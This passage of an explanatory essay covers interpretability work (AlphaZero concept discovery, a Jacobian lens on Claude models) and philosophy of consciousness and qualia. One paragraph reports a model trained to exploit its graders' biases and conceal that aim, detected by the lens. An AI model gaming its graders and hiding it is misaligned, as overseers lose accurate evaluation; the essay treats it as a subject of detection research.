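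When AlphaZero considers a position, it searches through possible continuations, prefers one line of play and rejects others. Schut and colleagues assumed that some concept explains the preference and that it corresponds to a direction $v$ in the network's activity. They looked for the simplest direction that scores the preferred line at least as high as the rejected one at every step:

$$\min \lVert v\rVert_1 \quad\text{such that}\quad v\cdot z_t^{+} \ge v\cdot z_t^{-} \;\text{ for every } t$$

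Here $z_t^{+}$ is the network's activity $t$ steps into the preferred line, and $z_t^{-}$ is its activity at the same point in the rejected one. Minimising $\lVert v\rVert_1$, the sum of the absolute values of the entries in $v$, favours directions with few nonzero entries, much as the autoencoder's penalty favours few features. A list of zeros would satisfy the condition as written, so a useful $v$ must score the preferred line above the rejected one by some margin. If AlphaZero preferred a line because it avoided something, the inequality is reversed.

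This produced many candidate concepts, and two filters removed nearly all of them. For the teaching filter, Schut and colleagues took an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the same move as the finished version on positions involving a given concept. They trained this student on some of those positions and tested it on others. For comparison, they also trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This filter removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates.

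The novelty filter compared 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games with the same number from human games. A concept passed only if patterns of activity from AlphaZero's games could reconstruct its direction better than patterns from human games could. The filter removed 27.1 per cent of the remaining concepts. About 17 of every 1,000 candidates would pass both filters.

Four grandmasters then tried to learn some of the surviving concepts without verbal descriptions. Each player first solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, then studied the same puzzles alongside AlphaZero's calculations, and finally tried new puzzles for the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The counts below are calculated from the percentages that Schut and colleagues report.

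| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) |

In one of the puzzles, White can develop a bishop by moving it straight to a good square, and the grandmaster did so. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further forward, to provoke Black into attacking it with a pawn, and then retreated it to the good square. The pawn's advance left a weakness near Black's king, which in one line of play allowed White to give up the queen and still have the better position. The grandmaster called the idea "clever". The grandmaster's score on puzzles about this concept rose from zero out of four to two out of four.

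Another concept involved playing for space while behind in material, and teaching it seems to have failed. A grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in one puzzle before the lesson but rejected AlphaZero's move in a similar puzzle afterwards. Schut and colleagues also noticed that players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their written comments but chose a different one. Those answers counted as wrong, although the players had evidently seen the idea.

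All four players improved, with their combined correct answers rising from 13 to 24, but there were only 52 puzzles at each stage. The later puzzles were different and may have been easier, and the players had practised the format. A group that saw new puzzles without studying AlphaZero's calculations would have helped to separate these explanations. Schut and colleagues wrote in the preprint that their results "show" an improvement. In the journal version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025), they wrote "suggest", which fits the evidence better.

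If the improvement is real, it is evidence that people can learn some concepts they lacked from examples alone. It is much weaker evidence about whether alien concepts exist, because the teaching filter would have removed any concept that the student network couldn't learn. Many of the rejected 97.6 per cent were probably familiar ideas or applied to only one position, so they shouldn't all be counted as alien concepts.

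It is also unclear how new the successful concepts were. Schut and colleagues say that the concepts often combine known chess concepts in ways that break the usual rules of thumb. Fodor could reply that the grandmasters already had all the parts and learned when to combine them. The concepts would then be complex, and learning a complex concept is a less demanding test than learning a primitive one.

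### Coining a word

Schut and colleagues say that their concepts are hard to label without oversimplifying. Their best label for one of them is roughly "dynamic piece maneuvers that span the chess board". They relied on the players' skill at generalising from examples instead of on better labels, but they expect that other subjects may require new language.

Been Kim, a member of the AlphaZero team, took up that idea with John Hewitt and Robert Geirhos in a 2025 paper, *We Can't Understand AI Using Our Existing Vocabulary*. They propose inventing words for machine concepts. This is fairly easy to try with a language model, because it stores each item in its vocabulary as a list of numbers. An engineer can add a made-up word, say "zorp", and adjust only its numbers until the model responds to it in a particular way. She can then use the word in ordinary requests, such as "give me a more zorp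 answer".

Such a word names a concept in the model, so she can refer to it without spelling it out. If the concept is unfamiliar, she still has to learn what "zorp" is like from the model's answers, much as an English speaker would have to learn Jahai smell words by smelling things.

What "zorp" means also depends on where the training examples came from. If she chose the answers because they had a quality she wanted, "zorp" names her own concept, which the model has learned to follow. To name one of the model's own concepts, she would have to start from a pattern inside the model and attach the word to that.

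### What a language model can put into words

Another way to find out what a model represents is to look for what it is ready to say. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, studied models that Anthropic makes, mainly Claude Sonnet 4.5. A language model processes text in layers, and at each point in the text it holds a long list of numbers, $h$, that the layers update in turn. The researchers measured how a small change to this list at layer $\ell$ affects the list at the final layer, from which the model chooses its words:

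$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right]$$

The change occurs at position $t$ in the text, and its effect appears at the same or a later position $t'$. The average covers these positions across a thousand prompts. Combining $J_\ell$ with the model's own rule for turning the final list into words gives one direction for each vocabulary item. The more the activity points in the direction for "spider", the more it inclines the model to say "spider" at some point. Gurnee and colleagues call the method the Jacobian lens.

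In one test, researchers asked the model to think of a sport and then name it. Just before it answered, "Soccer" was prominent in the lens. When they swapped the soccer direction for the rugby one and left the rest of the activity unchanged, the model answered "Rugby".

They then compared these word directions with the rest of what the model represents about a concept. They measured the whole pattern for a concept by recording the activity just before the model answered "Tell me about [concept]" and subtracting the average activity for 100 other concepts. They rebuilt as much of the pattern as they could from 16 word directions. The rebuilt part accounted for a median of only 6 to 7 per cent of the pattern's variance. They repeated the swapping experiment with the rebuilt part and with the remainder, scaled to the same size.

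| What they swapped | Trials in which the new item reached the model's top five answers |
|---|---|
| The word directions themselves | 88% |
| The part of the pattern built from word directions | 59% |
| The remainder of the pattern | 5% |

The remainder's 5 per cent fell to zero when the researchers prevented it from influencing the word directions at later layers. So the model's reports depend on a small part of what it represents. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, compares this to the way people are unaware of the brain circuits that adjust their posture.

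At least some of the other 93 per cent can be understood in human terms. In one experiment, the model continued text broken into lines of similar length, which requires keeping track of how many characters fit on a line. While it did this, no number words appeared in the lens, and exchanging the directions for numbers in the forties for those in the sixties did not move the line breaks. When the researchers asked about the length of a line, number words appeared and the model answered "46". The same exchange now changed its answer to "65". While continuing the text, the model had been using a character count, which is easy for people to understand, even though the count was not ready to be reported.

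The reverse also happens, where a word appears in the lens but the model doesn't use its direction for the task. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model passages in Spanish and swapped the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When asked to name a famous author in the passage's language, the model changed its answer from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. "Spanish" appeared in the lens about equally often during both tasks, so a description based on when the word appears would have missed the difference.

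The lens can identify only concepts that have a single entry in the model's vocabulary, so "prompt injection", a trick for hiding instructions in a model's input, shows up as two separate words. Its output for the first third of the layers is mostly unreadable, and Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether the model or the lens is the reason.

Results also depend on which lens researchers use. Gurnee and colleagues examined a model that another team had trained to exploit supposed biases in the systems that graded it, and to hide this aim. Their lens showed "reward" and "bias" as the model began to answer, even when the question was ordinary. The logit lens, an older method that reads the middle layers as if they were the last one, showed neither word at the same points. Researchers who find nothing may therefore only have used the wrong tool.

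The researchers cannot make sense of some readouts. They suggest that these may be noise, concepts without a single-word name, or real content that they fail to recognise. If the model has any concepts alien to humans, some of these readouts could reflect them, but so far nobody can tell such readouts apart from noise.

### What a predictive description achieves

An engineer can always define a feature exactly, just as she could define unit 4, by writing down the autoencoder's weights and the rule for calculating the feature's activity from $x$. But this may take thousands of numbers, and she would learn nothing from reading them. The description "racket sports" is easy to understand, but it only approximates the rule and doesn't explain why squash activates the feature less than tennis does. Even a description that predicted every value would leave open Quine's question of what exactly the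 feature stands for. A high score is therefore evidence that a description is a useful summary, but not that it defines the feature.

A human concept translates a feature only if the feature plays the same part in the network as the concept plays in a person's thinking, including its effects. Gurnee and colleagues came close to testing this. They swapped the direction for one country with that of another, such as France for China, and asked about the country's capital, language and continent. If the direction for "China" plays the part of our concept, one swap should correctly change all the answers. They ran 192 such trials with countries, months, animals and number words. The correct new answer ranked first in 76 trials, and in 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap. Swaps worked best for countries and badly for number words, perhaps because the model's working representation of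 a small number does not correspond to the word for it. On this evidence, "China" is a fair translation of its direction, but the case for "seven" is much weaker.

A scored description contributes most to a causal account, because it helps identify what a feature responds to, but it is only a start. A feature described as responding to reports of tennis and squash might instead respond to the word "racket", which is common in them, and only a passage about a noisy neighbour making a racket would reveal this. The description also leaves out how training produced the feature and what the feature does.

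Ayonrinde and Jaburi set a stricter standard for explanations of how a network reaches its answers. They call an explanation *explanatorily faithful* to the extent that its steps match the network's activity layer by layer. Matching the final answers is not enough. An arithmetic problem that Gurnee and colleagues gave to Claude Opus 4.5 shows the difference:

$$(4 + 17) \times 2 + 7$$

There are two ways to compute (4 + 17) × 2 + 7. The first is to add 4 and 17, double the result to get 42, and add 7. The second is to multiply out the brackets and add 8 + 34 + 7. Both give 49, so we can't tell from the model's answer which method it used. In the lens, however, 21 became prominent first, then 42 at a later layer, and then 49. Interventions on the model's activity confirmed that the values mattered in that order. The first method is therefore the more faithful explanation, and anyone who knows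 arithmetic can follow it.

The inspector who wants to know whether a bank's network represents forged signatures could use all of these methods. A feature whose best description is "forged signatures" would be a candidate. She would then need to suppress it to see whether the network starts to accept forgeries, and activate it on a genuine signature to see whether the network rejects it. If she finds no such feature, she should try another autoencoder before concluding that the network has no concept of forgery.

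## What follows for the explanation of consciousness

Once someone has traced (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 through a network's layers and found 21, then 42, then 49, there is little left to explain about how the network reached its answer. The American philosopher Joseph Levine argued that explanations of experience, by contrast, seem to leave something out however detailed they become. Hidden sensory codes may explain why people can't say how they recognise red, but that leaves open whether they also explain what seeing red is like.

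### The explanatory gap

Levine (1983), in *Materialism and Qualia*, compares the statement that heat is the motion of molecules with the statement that pain is the firing of C-fibres, a type of nerve fibre. Long before people knew what heat was, they knew that it feels warm, makes mercury expand and causes some gases to rise. Physics and chemistry explain how moving molecules can produce these effects, and Levine thinks this leaves nothing more to understand about heat.

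C-fibres explain what pain does. Sharp metal pierces the skin, nerve endings respond, C-fibres fire, and the person pulls away. But our concept of pain includes how it feels, and Levine finds nothing about C-fibres that explains why their firing feels this way rather than some other way. He makes the same point about colour. It seems we can imagine the brain process behind seeing green producing the look of a ripe red apple just as easily as we can imagine the process behind seeing red producing it. He calls this missing explanation an *explanatory gap*.

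The philosopher Saul Kripke had used a similar intuition to argue that pain is not a brain process. Levine's conclusion is weaker. Pain might be a brain process even if we can't understand why, so the gap does not refute materialism, the view that everything is physical. But it would leave us unable to tell which process pain is. Suppose we met aliens who behaved as if they were in pain but had hydraulic nervous systems, in which "D-valves" opened where our C-fibres would fire. Pain might be only the firing of C-fibres, or it might also include the opening of D-valves. Levine can't see what evidence would decide between the two.

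Some facts may have no explanation. Levine accepts that physicists cannot derive the strength of gravity from more basic laws. But he expects unexplained facts in fundamental physics, and thinks it would be odd to find one that appears only in highly organised systems such as brains. According to Closer To Truth's *Levine’s Explanatory Gap*, in his later work he increasingly doubts that physicalism can close the gap and moves towards strong emergentism, the view that physical processes give rise to experience but don't explain it.

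A learner whose sensory codes were bare tags could also easily imagine two of them swapped, because nothing it knew about its circuits would link a particular tag to a particular circuit. The explanatory gap could therefore come from how minds handle sensory codes rather than from the nature of pain or colour.

### Explaining why there seems to be a problem

The *hard problem* of consciousness is to explain why and how physical processes in the brain give rise to experience. In *The meta-problem of consciousness*, Chalmers asks why we think there is a hard problem. Drescher's gensyms and Schwarz's sensor variables are partial answers. Closer To Truth's *Meta-Problem of Consciousness* quotes another, from Andy Clark, Karl Friston and Sam Wilkinson. They describe the brain as an inference engine with many levels that re-codes raw sensory stimulation and comes to treat some mid-level conclusions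 as especially certain.

A simpler answer is that we have separate concepts for brains and experiences, and cannot get from one set to the other by reasoning. *Response to Chalmers' 'The Meta-Problem of Consciousness'* (2019) dismisses this as highly implausible. There is good reason to doubt this answer, since nobody can work out by reasoning alone that Mark Twain was Samuel Clemens, but people who learn this don't find it mysterious. A solution to the meta-problem has to explain why consciousness seems mysterious, as well as why we can't connect the concepts by reasoning.

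### Beings that would talk about redness

Philosophers use the word *zombie* for an imaginary being that is physically identical to a conscious human but has no experience. A zombie of this kind would say whatever we say, because the same physical causes would move its mouth. The blogger Scott Alexander starts from less in Astral Codex Ten's *P-Zombies Would Report Qualia*. His zombies have human abilities and ordinary human knowledge, but he does not assume that they talk about experience. He tries to show that they would:

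1. The zombies can report some of their mental processing but not all of it. A zombie that reads "PARIS IN THE THE SPRINGTIME" may report only one "the", as people do, because its speech draws on a late stage of processing that has already corrected the phrase.
2. A zombie looks at a rose and says that it is red. If we ask how it knows, it can't describe the chemistry of its eyes, because it may never have studied biology. It also won't say that its mouth just moved, because humans can tell a deliberate action from a spasm. It will say something like "I received some visual information, examined it and could tell that the rose was red."
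3. This information must be very detailed, because the zombie can use it to draw the petals and the bend of the stem. Alexander concludes that it is probably arranged as a two-dimensional grid.
4. The grid can't give the colours as numerical codes. Nobody could look at a table of such codes for a tenth of a second and say what picture it represents, yet a zombie can recognise a rose that quickly. Each point must present its colour in a form that needs no working out.
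5. A zombie that tried to describe this would say that each point conveys an "irreducible sudden intuitive sense of being the correct color". Alexander asks how that differs from a human's claim to experience the redness of red.

Alexander admits that his argument confuses him. It still seems to him that the zombies have no experience, and he is not sure which theory the argument supports. It helps epiphenomenalism, the view that experience has no physical effects, because it suggests that people would talk about experience even if experience did not cause them to. But it would then be a baffling coincidence that we claim to have experiences and also have them. Alexander thinks the argument may help most with theories that deny there is anything beyond the physical processes, since those theories have to explain the talk in some other way. He says they still do not explain why there seems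 to be someone there to appreciate the experience.

The fourth step is weaker than it looks. People are slow to read a table of colour codes because they have to see and interpret the numerals first. The six-unit machine's classifier uses numbers directly, and a zombie's visual system could do the same, as long as the part that produces speech had no access to them. The zombie would be unable to say how it recognised red, but it might admit this, like McDermott's robot, without claiming that red had a special inner quality. When Alexander writes "intuitive sense" in the fifth step, he already assumes much of what he wants to derive. He gives good reasons to expect that zombies couldn't describe red, but weaker reasons to expect that they would find it mysterious.

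Even a complete explanation of such reports might not settle the hard problem. White (2021), in *The Hard Problem Isn't Getting Any Easier*, argues that each of the main positions can account for the reports, and that we have no way to tell which account is correct. This may be too pessimistic about some positions. If neuroscientists traced every step from the eye to the spoken word and found only physical causes, it would be hard to maintain that something non-physical caused the reports, but an epiphenomenalist could accept the finding without changing their view.

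### Whether anything answers to the name

In *Quining Qualia*, Dennett (1988) says that philosophers have traditionally taken qualia to be ineffable, private, directly known to the person who has them, and *intrinsic*, meaning that an experience has them in itself and not through its relations to other things. He argues that nothing is special in any of these ways, and concludes that "there simply are no qualia at all". He does not deny that people have conscious experiences, or that those experiences have properties.

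One of his arguments is that you don't know directly whether your qualia have changed. If you woke up and found that the grass looked red and the sky looked yellow, you would probably conclude that a surgeon had swapped your qualia during the night. But she could have produced the same surprise either by reversing the signals near the start of your visual system or by reversing only the links to memory that you use to compare today's colours with yesterday's. On the traditional view, only the first operation changes your qualia, and you could not tell from your own experience which one she had performed.

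A defender of qualia can reply that we know our present qualia directly and rely on memory only to compare them with past ones. This reply is consistent, but it implies that we know much less directly, since we could not know in this way whether today's red was the same as yesterday's.

Dennett accepts that some properties are ineffable in practice. He describes an old spy trick in which two agents identify each other by fitting together the halves of a torn Jello box. The torn edge is so irregular that no usable description would let anyone make a matching piece. The only easy way to specify its shape is to point to the other half. Similarly, someone who hears an osprey for the first time can refer to the sound as whatever her hearing has just detected, even though she could not describe it fully.

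The torn box is a better model for a bird call than for pure red, which seems too simple to describe. Dennett, like Drescher and McDermott, answers that an experience seems simple because we cannot analyse our own response to it.

### Keeping the word and changing the description

Chrisley and Sloman agree that nothing has all four of the properties traditionally attributed to qualia, but deny that this shows there are no qualia. They compare talk of qualia to an illusion, in which you see a real object that looks different from how it is, rather than a hallucination, in which there is no object. In their view, "qualia" refers to real features of the mind's virtual machinery, which seem private and ineffable to the person who has them.

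Critics may say that Chrisley and Sloman have changed the subject, since "qualia" just means private, ineffable qualities. The two reply that this confuses a word's meaning with what it refers to. Ancient people, for example, were talking about gold even though they had false beliefs about it. On a causal theory of reference, "qualia" likewise refers to the internal states that cause and regulate our use of the word, even if we describe those states badly.

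This could make it too easy for a word to refer to something. "Witch" would refer to whatever made people talk about witches, and "phlogiston" to whatever made chemists talk about a substance that burning things were supposed to release. Chrisley and Sloman therefore require the causes of the talk to be unified enough to count as one kind of thing. They believe that humans and some other animals have suitable states, but accept that research could prove them wrong. If it did, humans would have no qualia, but a robot with the right states could.

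Much of their disagreement with Dennett is about the word. He says that a biologist could call DNA *élan vital*, the old name for a supposed life force, but that this would be foolish because the term has so many false associations. He also says that whether to deny that something exists or redefine it is often a matter of tactics.

But there is also a factual disagreement, because Chrisley and Sloman predict that one kind of state underlies talk about consciousness. If they are wrong, we need to explain why several false appearances all seem to concern the same thing. They also see a difficulty for anyone who calls consciousness a hallucination, since it seems only a conscious being can hallucinate. A revisionist can avoid this by saying that experience exists but people are wrong about its nature.

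### Whether "I am in pain" can be true

Schwarz thinks experience only appears to have special non-physical properties, and he calls this appearance an illusion. But he denies that we are mistaken when we say that people feel pain. He imagines Bob, an entirely physical being whose sensor variables take a certain setting when he burns his fingers. Members of Bob's community say a sentence, Q, when their variables have that setting, and Q works roughly as "I am feeling pain" does in English.

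When Bob burns his fingers and says Q, he follows the rules of his language correctly, so Schwarz would call the sentence true. By a stricter standard, a sentence is true only if it represents the world as being a certain way and the world is that way. Bob could understand both Q and a full physical description of himself and still see no contradiction in accepting the description and denying Q. Schwarz therefore doubts that Q represents any physical fact. By the stricter standard, Q would be neither true nor false.

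On a different theory of meaning, Q would represent whatever brain activity normally caused Bob to say it, and would then be true by the stricter standard too. Chrisley and Sloman rely on a similar causal link for the word "qualia", but Schwarz doubts that causal theories of this kind can explain very much. The two standards therefore differ on what Bob's sentence means, not on what happens in Bob when he burns his fingers.

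Realists about experience can accept everything Schwarz says about why Bob utters Q, but they reply that he has explained the report and not why burns hurt. Their best support is Kripke's point about heat. Scientists can explain heat without explaining the sensation of heat because the two can be separated, but pain can't be separated from the sensation of pain, because to have the sensation *is* to be in pain. Calling pain an illusion doesn't help, since an illusion of pain would also hurt.

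A revisionist can agree that burns really hurt, but she denies that introspection reveals what hurting is. To answer her, the realist needs a reason to trust introspection about the *nature* of pain as well as about whether pain is present. Levine's explanatory gap shows that pain does not seem physical to us, but pain might not seem physical to a learner with hidden codes either, even if its pain were entirely physical.

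### Chalmers's dilemma

Many physicalists answer the argument about Mary by appealing to phenomenal concepts, special concepts people have for their own experiences. Chalmers (2006) argues in *Phenomenal Concepts and the Explanatory Gap* that this strategy cannot work. For it to succeed, these concepts would have to explain why we know about our experiences but can't deduce them from physical facts, and physical facts would have to explain why we have the concepts.

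Let $P$ be the complete physical truth about the world, and let $C$ be the claim that our concepts have the special features. Chalmers asks whether we can conceive of a world in which $P$ is true and $C$ is false.

- If we can, physical facts do not fully explain $C$. There is now a gap between brains and concepts, which is as much of a problem as the gap between brains and experience.
- If we can't, zombies would also have concepts with the special features. But zombies would not be in our position, since they would have no experiences to know about. So $C$ does not explain our position.

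The second half of the dilemma depends on what zombies could know. Chalmers imagines a zombie version of Mary and compares what the two would gain when they first saw red.

| What she gains | Mary | Zombie Mary |
|---|---|---|
| An ability to group red things by sight | Yes | Yes |
| Knowledge that "I am in this state now" | Yes | Yes |
| Substantial new knowledge of what seeing red is like | Yes | No |

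The philosopher Katalin Balog suggests that a zombie could recognise its own brain states directly and say something true about them when it used the word "consciousness". Chalmers replies that such recognition would give the zombie only the trivial knowledge that this sort of state is this sort of state. The six-unit machine's controller was in much the same situation when it first received the label "unit 7".

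In *The Phenomenal Concept Strategy*, Carruthers and Veillet defend the strategy against the dilemma. In *Leaving the Dream Behind*, Murillo-Lara (2023) objects that Chalmers is wrong about why zombies can't share our position. Zombies lack a kind of mental state that we have, which Murillo-Lara argues makes them unsuitable for the second half of the argument.

Chalmers thinks the most reasonable reply is to accept the first half of the dilemma. A physicalist could say that an experience just is a certain brain process, that the special features of our concepts are also physical properties, and that neither identity has a further explanation. Chalmers allows that this position is consistent, but he says that appealing to the special concepts would then not support physicalism, because the physicalist would already need some other reason to accept identities that nobody can explain.

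The concession in this reply is smaller than it first appears. Chalmers grants that a physical account might explain why neither we nor zombies can deduce our beliefs about experience from physical facts. He objects that it would not explain why our beliefs are true. If experience is a brain process, they are true because that process occurs. The dilemma does not settle whether experience is a brain process, which was the original question. Chalmers says he is not trying to refute physicalism here, only to show that special concepts don't support it.

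### An explanation beyond human concepts

In 1989 the philosopher Colin McGinn proposed that there is a natural explanation of how brains produce experience, but that human minds cannot grasp it. Monkeys can understand things that rats can't, and he saw no reason to expect that humans could understand everything. He argued that we are acquainted with experience only through introspection and with the brain only through perception, and that we can't form a concept of what connects them from either source.

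McGinn thinks we lack an understanding of the link between brain and experience, which is different from claiming that "red" has no definition. The controller in the six-unit machine can't define "unit 4", but the engineer can explain how the unit works. Conversely, a student may know the definition of every term in a mathematical proof and still be unable to follow it. A definition of red would not supply the understanding McGinn thinks we lack. Seeing red would not supply it either, because people can gain the concept that way without learning how their brains produce the experience.

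Our failure to explain consciousness so far is weak evidence for McGinn's view. Nobody had Newton's concept of gravity before he worked it out, but other people could then learn it. Scientists also form concepts of things they neither see nor introspect, such as electrons. McGinn replied that scientists introduce such concepts to explain physical observations, which would never require them to mention experience. But scientists can also try to explain what people report about their experiences, as well as what they observe in brains. This weakens McGinn's argument that they cannot explain consciousness, though it does not guarantee that they will.

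### What hidden codes suggest about other minds

Open Philanthropy interviewed Drescher because it wanted to know which kinds of beings deserve moral concern, and so might benefit from its grants. Luke Muehlhauser, the analyst who spoke to him, guessed that scientists would eventually describe consciousness as a set of interacting algorithms, as many now describe memory or face recognition. He wanted to find algorithms that a designer would expect to feel like human consciousness "from the inside". They would have to do at least four things:

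- produce something like ordinary human experience
- explain the illusions that occur in experience
- explain why people are confused about their own consciousness
- fit what researchers know about the effects of brain damage and drugs

Codes that a system cannot inspect mainly help with the third condition. Muehlhauser thought it somewhat plausible that such codes could be part of a suitable design, along with Drescher's internal recorder, a simple model of the self and perhaps other processes. He thought that finding a design that met all four conditions might not by itself show that human brains work similarly, though it could narrow the search. Neither he nor Drescher claims that a system is conscious just because it uses codes it can't inspect.

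Drescher also distinguishes systems that respond to each situation in a fixed way, such as thermostats and perhaps insects, from systems that predict the results of their actions and choose the actions whose results they value most. He thinks systems with only fixed responses are probably not conscious. But he agreed with Muehlhauser that adding algorithms could in principle make a system conscious of such responses, since people sneeze by reflex and also experience what sneezing is like.

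The two men's discussion of pain bears more directly on morality. Drescher suggests that we are built to avoid certain sensations and then mistake this tendency for a badness in the sensations. Many philosophers think instead that people avoid pain because they recognise that it is bad in itself. Drescher mentions pain asymbolia, a condition in which patients seem to receive normal pain signals but show no drive to avoid what causes them. The condition may be evidence that the sensation can occur without the avoidance, but it doesn't settle whether a pain that nobody minded would still matter morally.

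According to the interview notes, people who agreed on a complete scientific explanation of consciousness might still disagree about moral status. One way to explore such disagreements is to ask, for each feature of the algorithms, how much a being would matter if that feature were different or absent. This could reveal what someone's intuitions about animals or AI systems depend on, but not whether those intuitions were right. Drescher's view relies on *subjunctive reciprocity*, roughly the idea that your choice about how to treat others can be linked to how they would choose to treat you, even if neither choice causes the other. On that view, moral status may or may not require consciousness.
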